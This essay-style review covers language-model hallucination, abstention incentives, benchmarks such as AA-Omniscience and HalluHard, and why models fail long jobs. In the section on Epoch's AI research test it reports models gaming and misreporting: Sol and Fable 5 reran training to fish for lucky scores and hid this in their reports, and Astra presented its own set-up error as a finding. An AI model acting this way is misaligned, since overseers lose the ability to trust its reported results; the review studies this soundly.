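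The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and be careful elsewhere. Models did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

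This evidence shows that current tests reward guessing, but not that they cause it. Testing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which models trained by reinforcement learning also earned a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments included competition-style mathematics, where a developer can check every answer, so the results may not carry over fully to obscure facts.

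Users and software, like tests, can pressure a model to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. Software can require an answer, as the compulsory field did in Kwon's experiment.

Web search can supply many missing facts, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Sometimes a search finds nothing, and under right-or-wrong grading a guess still has a higher expected score than no answer.

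### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best known is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. The proof numbers every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

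The proof is valid, but the truth in it depends on the models' outputs. For any model, there is some conceivable set of truths that it would get wrong. It doesn't follow that the model is wrong about our world in any way that matters. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one. They also list real problems that are too hard for any model with limited computing time, such as writing out every string of a given length, but a model could answer that it can't finish these tasks.

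Their definition also counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with outside sources of knowledge. Infinitely many possible errors also need not mean frequent errors, because the frequency depends on how often people ask the questions involved. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem and acknowledges that the impossibility disappears when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

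Kalai and Vempala write that their theorem should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and a model can fall outside the theorem by no longer imitating the frequencies of its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer the stored questions, work out sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. If the database were correct, the program would never hallucinate.

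Such a program would be very limited, which raises the question of how much a system has to leave unanswered to avoid all errors. Imamura examines this for yes-or-no questions in formal mathematics. He shows that no program can always finish, never be wrong, and still answer every question that has a proof or a disproof in a standard theory of arithmetic. A program could search through all possible proofs, but some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and for those the search would never end. To always finish, the program has to stop searching at some point, and it will sometimes stop before it reaches a proof or disproof that exists.

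*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. A system that reasons consistently and always answers must be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. The system can again avoid these errors if it is allowed to answer "I don't know" and has some limit on how long it tries.

These theorems limit what a system can answer without error. Imamura points out that they don't estimate how often models hallucinate in practice. They also don't prevent a model from getting Oasis's first gig right, or from admitting that it doesn't know a stranger's birthday. To abstain when it should, a model needs some signal that it lacks the answer, and it must act on that signal.

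### What happens inside a model that can't answer

Researchers have found signals of this kind inside language models. Even simple statistical tools can often detect from a network's internal activity whether a question has an answer. Other work has traced some hallucinations to misfires in circuits that recognise the names of people and things.

To investigate why models answer anyway, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that left out the necessary information. Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. The researchers took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an admission such as "I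 don't know". A positive result means the model leans towards answering.

For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and almost 98% of the time its sign matched what the model did next. So the models often answered unanswerable questions even though their internal activity carried some information that they shouldn't.

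The margin is roughly the sum of contributions from the network's attention heads and other layers, so the researchers could work out which parts mattered. In a typical model, about 5% of the parts clearly affected the choice. Those that favoured answering tended to act in the earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

Even when the researchers multiplied the later parts' output by 1,000, the models answered about as many unanswerable questions as before. A small separate classifier, which read the output of each important part individually instead of adding the outputs up, chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did. It also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion weights.

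These models are small by current standards, and a question with no answer differs from one whose answer the model has forgotten, so DeepSeek-V3 might have no comparable signal about Kalai's birthday. But for the questions Nguyen and colleagues used, the models contained useful information about when to abstain and often failed to use it. This suggests that developers could prevent some false statements without giving a model more facts.

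## How often do current models answer wrongly instead of admitting ignorance?

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. It doesn't distinguish between wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. The difference matters to anyone relying on the model, because they may not look up the right answer unless the model responds "I don't know."

SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of obscure facts, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. When Kalai and colleagues ran it, Gemini 3 Pro got almost twice as many questions right as Claude Opus 4.5, but both gave about the same number of wrong answers. Gemini abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude on a third.

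### What the hallucination rate measures

People wrote SimpleQA's questions by hand, which makes the test slow to extend. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a larger test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried each one on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

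One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, 25 counts as partly correct, and 28.0 is wrong. The models have no search or other tools, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and abstains a times, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

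hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a very high rate. The index, which the company now calls the net score, subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That rate means it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 40.5% of all the questions. Its index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was therefore about 13.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 58%, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Its index of 10 implies that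 it got about 43% right and 33% wrong.

Claude's and Gemini's answers were wrong equally often, 43% of the time if we leave aside partly correct ones. Claude has a much lower hallucination rate because it answered less often, while Gemini scores slightly higher on the index.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. The index weights the two equally. If the harm is more than about one and a half times the good, Claude is better.

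Descriptions of the hallucination rate are often wrong. The DeepLearning.AI article calls it the share of wrong answers among all answers, which would make Gemini's rate about 40% instead of 88%. Artificial Analysis (2026), which invented the measure, also described it imprecisely when announcing results for Claude Fable 5.1. It wrote that the model attempted to respond to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, but according to the announcement's other figures, that share is about 80%. The 72.6% is lower because it leaves out partly correct answers, as the formula requires.

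### How the rates changed in 2026

The table shows results from the original version of the test. All values except the index are percentages. Some columns are calculated from published figures and may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 26 | −6 | 58 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 | 56 |
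| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 58 | 10 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 88 | 13 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57 | 37 | 86 | 20 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 64 | 43 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73 | 43 | 26 |

Answers became more trustworthy mainly because the models knew more. Hallucination rates followed no steady trend. GPT-5.5's rate was about 86% in April, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol's was 92%. The rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September, while the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4 percentage points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). So OpenAI did not achieve the lower rate by making the model refuse questions it could answer.

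Anthropic's models moved the other way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 gained 7 index points over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Fable 5.1 had slightly more knowledge than Fable 5 but guessed more often, and the two effects cancelled out.

In October the company replaced the test with version 1.1. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell, but the company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing easy questions should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, because the rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. But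 the new questions and the new grading model could change the hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy, with 79% right, and net score, with 67. The model therefore got about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates on the page, at 4% each. A fall from 88% to 4% in about a year is too large for a change of questions to explain, so Google has almost certainly changed how its models behave when they don't know.

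Carbon's low hallucination rate doesn't mean that it knows more than Fable. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score can be no higher than that, so with a 4% hallucination rate, it can have answered no more than about 66% of the questions correctly. It probably gave a wrong answer to fewer than one question in twenty, compared with about one in eight for Fable.

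LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. A model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer. One that never answered would score zero on both the hallucination rate and the index, and that index score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's. Its hallucination rate could still be high or low, because accuracy doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried the model on release complained of more hallucination, but first impressions are weaker evidence than a measured rate.

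Fable's scores may include some answers from other models. When a safety filter flags a question to Fable 5, an older Claude model answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its tests, mostly on scientific questions. It also tested Fable 5.2 with a fallback model.

### One model can have very different rates

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its launch page listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three hours later, the page listed 2% and 9.4%, according to archived copies described in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would better reflect the model people could use. That month, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol.

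Figures of 2% and 51% could both be true of one model. Suppose it answers 96% of everyday questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to half of the rest. It then makes a false statement on 2% of all the questions, but its AA-Omniscience rate is 50%, because that formula counts only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Someone who asks common questions will see few errors, but a specialist who asks hard ones may see many. One OpenAI model did much better than its predecessor on both measures.

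Most tests also require a single short answer, whereas people often ask for an explanation and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims. A judging system then checks whether each source exists and, by reading its full text, whether it supports the claim. Without web search, the hallucination rate was 46.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 74.8% for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

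These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. *HalluHard* checks the claims a model chooses to make, so a correct claim lowers the rate, whereas the AA-Omniscience formula ignores correct answers. A model without search is also likely to make mistakes when asked for exact citations, which a lawyer would normally have to look up. People do ask models for references, though, and a fluent reply that includes an invented case is worse than no reply. In later turns, the model may also build on its own earlier mistake.

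### What search changes

AA-Omniscience takes its questions from published sources, so a model that could find the right page should be able to answer most of them by reading instead of from memory. Its results for models without tools therefore overstate how often the same models would be wrong in a product that searches the web.

Models still hallucinate when they can search the web. The best setup in the original *HalluHard* study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Search makes it easy for a model to cite a real judgment or paper, but the model can still attribute claims to the source that aren't in it. A search that returns a lot of text also reintroduces the difficulties of a long context.

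Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of what it knows may search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 16% of their questions right, but they suggest that a model like it could suit work with search tools because it admitted ignorance so often. A model that guesses on 9 out of 10 of the questions it can't answer seems less likely to look up the answers. Some knowledge still helps, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

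### Do better reasoners make fewer factual errors?

Models that reason better tend to know more, but they are not reliably less likely to guess when they do not know an answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that scores well below both on most tests, did better than either on AA-Omniscience.

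The same is true of the frontier models. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the general index, but their hallucination rates were 51% and 73%, respectively. In November, Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 at its highest effort setting. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's.

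The index averages nine tests of professional work, coding, science and general knowledge, so it does not measure reasoning alone. One of the tests is AA-Omniscience itself, which contributes 10% of the total through accuracy and 5% through the hallucination rate. This overlap makes the index and factual reliability agree slightly more than they otherwise would. The hallucination rate's small weight also gives developers little reason to reduce guessing. If Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 57% to 4% and nothing else changed, its index score would rise by less than 3 points.

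Thinking for longer seems to improve models' knowledge more than their willingness to admit ignorance. When Fable 5.2 went from high to maximum effort, its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 77% to 79%, while its implied hallucination rate stayed at about 57%. Because that rate is calculated from rounded figures, it could have changed by several points. The results fit the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, which is different from recognizing that they have no fact to recall.

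This evidence suggests that a model's willingness to abstain depends heavily on how a company trains it, and that models that reason well can also be willing to abstain. Gemini 4 Argon has a 4% hallucination rate and scores 97.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it keeps its history. This supports Khoja and Hiscott's view that ordinary engineering can fix hallucination, at least on short questions where a wrong answer is easy to identify and penalise. It also counts against treating a high hallucination rate as a sign of weak reasoning.

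### How do people compare?

Jackson and colleagues report no results for people on AA-Omniscience. An ordinary adult would know very few of the answers but might still score respectably on the index. Someone who got 2% right, guessed wrongly on 5% and left the rest blank would have a hallucination rate of about 5% and an index of −3. This person would beat GPT-5, which scored −10 with 39% right, but would score far below Fable 5.2.

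This comparison makes people look better than they are, because most of these questions don't tempt them to guess. Most people have no number in mind for the heating value of coal coke and can easily admit it, whereas a model can always produce a plausible number. People go wrong more often when they half-remember something, and experiments have repeatedly found them overconfident on hard general-knowledge questions. Those experiments often make people choose an answer and state their confidence in it, so they don't show how often the same people would have abstained.

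Artificial Analysis notes that people with doctorates in the relevant subject got 65% right on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even with web access. So people make many errors on hard questions, and search doesn't much help someone who doesn't understand the subject. But GPQA is multiple choice and gives no credit for abstaining, so an expert has the same reason to guess as a model.

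A better comparison would be to test specialists on the AA-Omniscience questions from their own field, without notes and with the same instruction to admit ignorance. They would half-remember many of the answers, as a model seems to. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is better or worse than a careful expert's rate.

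## Do memory and factual errors explain why models fall short at long jobs?

Someone with a reference book can usually correct a wrong answer to a single question in a few minutes. In a job that takes days, later work builds on earlier work, so one false figure or forgotten instruction can spoil much of what follows. If memory and factual reliability are what models still lack, forgetting and factual errors should explain most of their failures at long jobs.

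Models still fail most long jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes another large gain for Fable 5.2.

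GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, is harder still. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two highest scores are 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Some of the shortfall comes from safety filters rather than a lack of ability, since the filters sometimes stop these models from doing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The scores alone don't show what causes the rest.

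### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, argued that big companies make little use of language models because it is hard to get normal human labour out of the models, not because managers are stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help edit his show by doing jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips.

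The tools did these jobs passably but did not improve with practice. A human editor who gets corrections, thinks about what went wrong and watches how the audience responds will be much better after six months, but the model handles its hundredth transcript no better than its first. Patel could rewrite the model's instructions after every mistake, but he compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next student a written account of the error.

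Patel's complaint is about continual learning. A perfect record of every past transcript would not satisfy him unless it made the next one better.

In December 2025 Patel gave the same explanation but said more about how the problem might be solved. Developers were paying for large numbers of exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In the essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026, with real progress following gradually, as it has with learning from context since GPT-3. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he estimated that human-level continual learning was another 5 to 10 years away.

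Surgeons and pilots practise on exercises before they start work and also learn on the job, so the choice he offers between the two is too stark. His better point is that people don't have to practise on every piece of software they might one day use.

### How small errors add up

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on learning, is that small error rates compound over many steps. If a job has n steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the job with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 37% of 100-step jobs and about one in 23,000 jobs of 1,000 steps.

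Now suppose the model also catches and repairs 90% of its errors. Only one step in a thousand stays wrong, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. It then completes 90% of the 100-step jobs and 37% of the 1,000-step jobs.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and equally easy to catch, but real errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on the 80% of jobs it understands but gets 5% of steps wrong on the 20% it misunderstands. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 80% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

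Clustering also affects how much checking helps. If the model reviews its work with the same misunderstanding that caused the errors, it may catch none of them, and its success rate stays at 80%. A test written by somebody who understands the job might catch 90% of the errors, which would raise the rate to 92%. So the source of a check can matter more than how often the model checks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. If models made errors at a constant rate per minute of work, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time would be about a third of the time horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. METR's 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that this length was roughly a fifth of the time horizon. Models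 therefore failed more short tasks, and completed more long ones, than they would at a constant error rate. Some tasks are evidently hard for a model whatever their length.

Models have since improved quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment that METR published in November (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is an estimate of the pace of progress, not a new time horizon.

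Games give another way to separate length from difficulty. Slay the Spire is a strategy card game in which each run takes a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic setting, playing through the screen without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that setting but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The hardest setting is much less forgiving but not much longer, so Astra's trouble there must come mainly from the quality of its decisions.

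### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three of his tasks to models. He chose these tasks because they needed long planning, creativity and taste. The models failed all three, according to his account, which Epoch AI published.

Epoch then built a larger test of 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

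*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of capability. But none of the six met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

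A model that scores 65% may still rarely produce usable work. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95%, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. This is one reason all-or-nothing measures like the automation rate can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly. This has already happened with basic chart-making, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

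The October failures that Hong and colleagues describe don't look much like forgetting. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text each could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

Astra's report was false because Astra did not check whether a strange result came from its own set-up. Missing or forgotten facts were not the cause, since the 22% figure was correct and so, presumably, was Astra's record of the settings it had chosen. Most scientists learn to check their set-up after a few embarrassing mistakes, which supports Patel's view. But textbooks are full of the same advice, and Astra's training data surely included it.

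In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but still crammed so much into its own chart that it communicated badly. A designer at Epoch made a clean, simple chart from the same brief. Fable failed to pick up the style of examples it had in front of it, so storage wasn't the problem. Similarly, the models that Yen and colleagues tested gained little from long lists of examples. Poor perception may also have contributed, if Fable couldn't see its chart as a reader would.

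Hong and colleagues say that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that need judgement. They add that if an employee had handed in any of these results, somebody would have rejected or revised it. This standard is slightly harsh for a single attempt, because colleagues routinely revise one another's drafts. The experienced staff who set the standard also had months of feedback that the models did not get.

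### When the user does give feedback

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, gave feedback when he tried out Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course as something enjoyable. The poet W. H. Auden taught the course in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. The model researched the syllabus, wrote pieces on 35 major works, built a website, and had separate agents check its claims against the sources. Neither Mollick nor the other AI systems that checked the work found major errors.

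The problem was the model's taste. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them. Each repair took minutes, but the model noticed none of the problems itself. Mollick wonders whether some of this happened because he failed to say what he wanted, which is reasonable, since someone else might have considered the first version a sound syllabus.

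He concludes that the model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. This is one user's experience with a few projects, but the Auden site shows how a long job can be factually reliable even when the model's recall isn't, as long as sources exist and something checks the text against them.

### Research with no answer to copy

Epoch also tested whether models can do AI research from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model further. The models had no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

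On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training and seems to have copied earlier methods. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models claimed more than that. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest-scoring ones. Scores vary by chance, so this makes a method look better than it is. If repeats of a useless method have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that both knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

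Better factual knowledge wouldn't have prevented these misleading statements, because the models already knew the truth. Preventing them would take training that makes models report what they know, or a reviewer who checks every result.

The study's most useful finding for the missing-parts view is that three models didn't match the original result even though they had been given the SDPO paper or had probably been trained on it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the work, and their training text probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without citing a source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. The researchers gave the third model, Fable 5, the text of the paper.

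This is close to a direct test of the missing-parts view, and supplying the missing knowledge did not bring performance up to the human level. Owen and Bye take this as evidence that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. But the experiment covered only one method on one task, and AI training experiments are difficult enough to get right that competent people also sometimes fail to reproduce a published result.

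Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents worked on two research questions that people had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. The agents could hardly have finished the engineering if they had kept losing track of the project, so forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the failure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which also draws on two case studies, argues that the usual benchmarks miss such failures because they contain only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

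### Long jobs that succeeded

Models have completed some very large jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. One engineer supervised the work.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work of directing the agents. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and the engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

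Neither job would have fitted in a context window. At ten tokens a line, Bun's original code alone would be more than 5 million tokens. But most of what the agents needed to remember was in the code, where they could look it up. Unlike a separate note, the code was always up to date because it was what they were changing.

Programmers can also check a rewrite unusually precisely, because the new program should do what the old one did and they can run the same tests on both. Bun moved to Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that contain certain common mistakes. The tests and the compiler don't rely on the model's understanding of the code, so they can catch errors that the model would miss on rereading its own work.

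The work can also be split into pieces, and an error in one file needn't ruin the others. Under the formula pⁿ, a single wrong step makes the whole job fail, but a program with a few hundred faults in half a million lines may still be useful while people find and fix them.

Models have had the most practice of this kind in software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, notes that Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a programming test, which leaves almost no room to improve. Nobody has published a count of the big rewrites that failed. Anthropic owns Bun, and GitHub sells the agent it rebuilt, so both companies had good reason to publicise the rewrites that succeeded.

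Files and a measurable target aren't enough on their own. The models in Epoch's research test had both, but their target was a noisy score that they could raise by luck. That is a much weaker check than a test suite, which passes or fails code for a definite reason.

### Which failures would memory or better facts fix?

The table sorts the failures above by what might have prevented them. The causes are inferences from what the models did, since none of the studies compared a model with and without a particular ability.

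| What went wrong | Likely cause | Would lasting memory help? | Would better factual knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra reported its own set-up error as a finding | Judgement | Next time, if somebody had corrected it | No |
| Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite many examples | Learning from examples, taste, perhaps perception | Next time, with feedback | No |
| Sol and Fable 5 repeated runs to get lucky scores | Pursuing the score instead of the purpose | No | No |
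| Fable 5.1 gave up on a method it had probably read about | Carrying out an idea | A little, by recording what it had tried | No |
| Fable 5.2 made an accurate but joyless course | Taste, or an unclear request | Next time, for the same user | No |
| Fable 5.2 interpreted poems without considering Auden's views | Failure to consult sources | No | Partly |

Forgotten context probably didn't cause any of these failures, and only one partly involved factual knowledge. This is some evidence against the claim that memory and facts are the main things keeping models from general intelligence.

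The list is biased, though, because people who write about failures pick the striking ones. A model that overlooked a line of its instructions would just lose a point for a missed requirement. The Remote Labor Index's failure categories can also hide memory errors. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, its early breakdown classed 45.6% of failures as below professional standard and 35.7% as incomplete or malformed. A project can be incomplete because the agent forgot part of the client's brief, ran out of time, or couldn't do the part it left out.

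Better factual accuracy would help most in long jobs that depend on many specific claims and have no convenient source to check them against. For example, one invented case makes a legal memo bad, however good its argument is. Better memory would help most in jobs where the needed information is scattered over months of conversation and nobody keeps it in files, such as managing a client relationship or a negotiation.

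Patel's argument is about what happens "next time", a phrase that appears in half of the table's rows. If a reviewer spends half an hour correcting each of the 200 charts a model makes in a year, that takes 100 hours. Correcting an employee who needs help with only the first 20 takes 10 hours, even if the employee's first chart was no better than the model's. Epoch's test can't measure this difference, because every model got one attempt and no comments.

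The failures of judgement may be faults of reasoning that a longer memory would not fix, as anyone who holds the shallow-reasoning view would expect. Or people may acquire judgement largely by doing a job badly at first and getting feedback, in which case a model that could learn this way would acquire it too. Having the same models do the Epoch tasks twenty times, with an editor's comments after each attempt, could help decide between these explanations.

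## Does general intelligence require memory and reliable facts?

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), neither gave a definition or named a test. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived. All three could look up the same test scores, but whether those scores amount to AGI depends on how it is defined. The definition also determines how much a poor memory or a false statement counts against a model.

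### What each definition asks for

Learning was part of the idea of artificial general intelligence from the beginning. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Legg coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book's definition included learning to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. Neither definition specifies how long the learning has to last.

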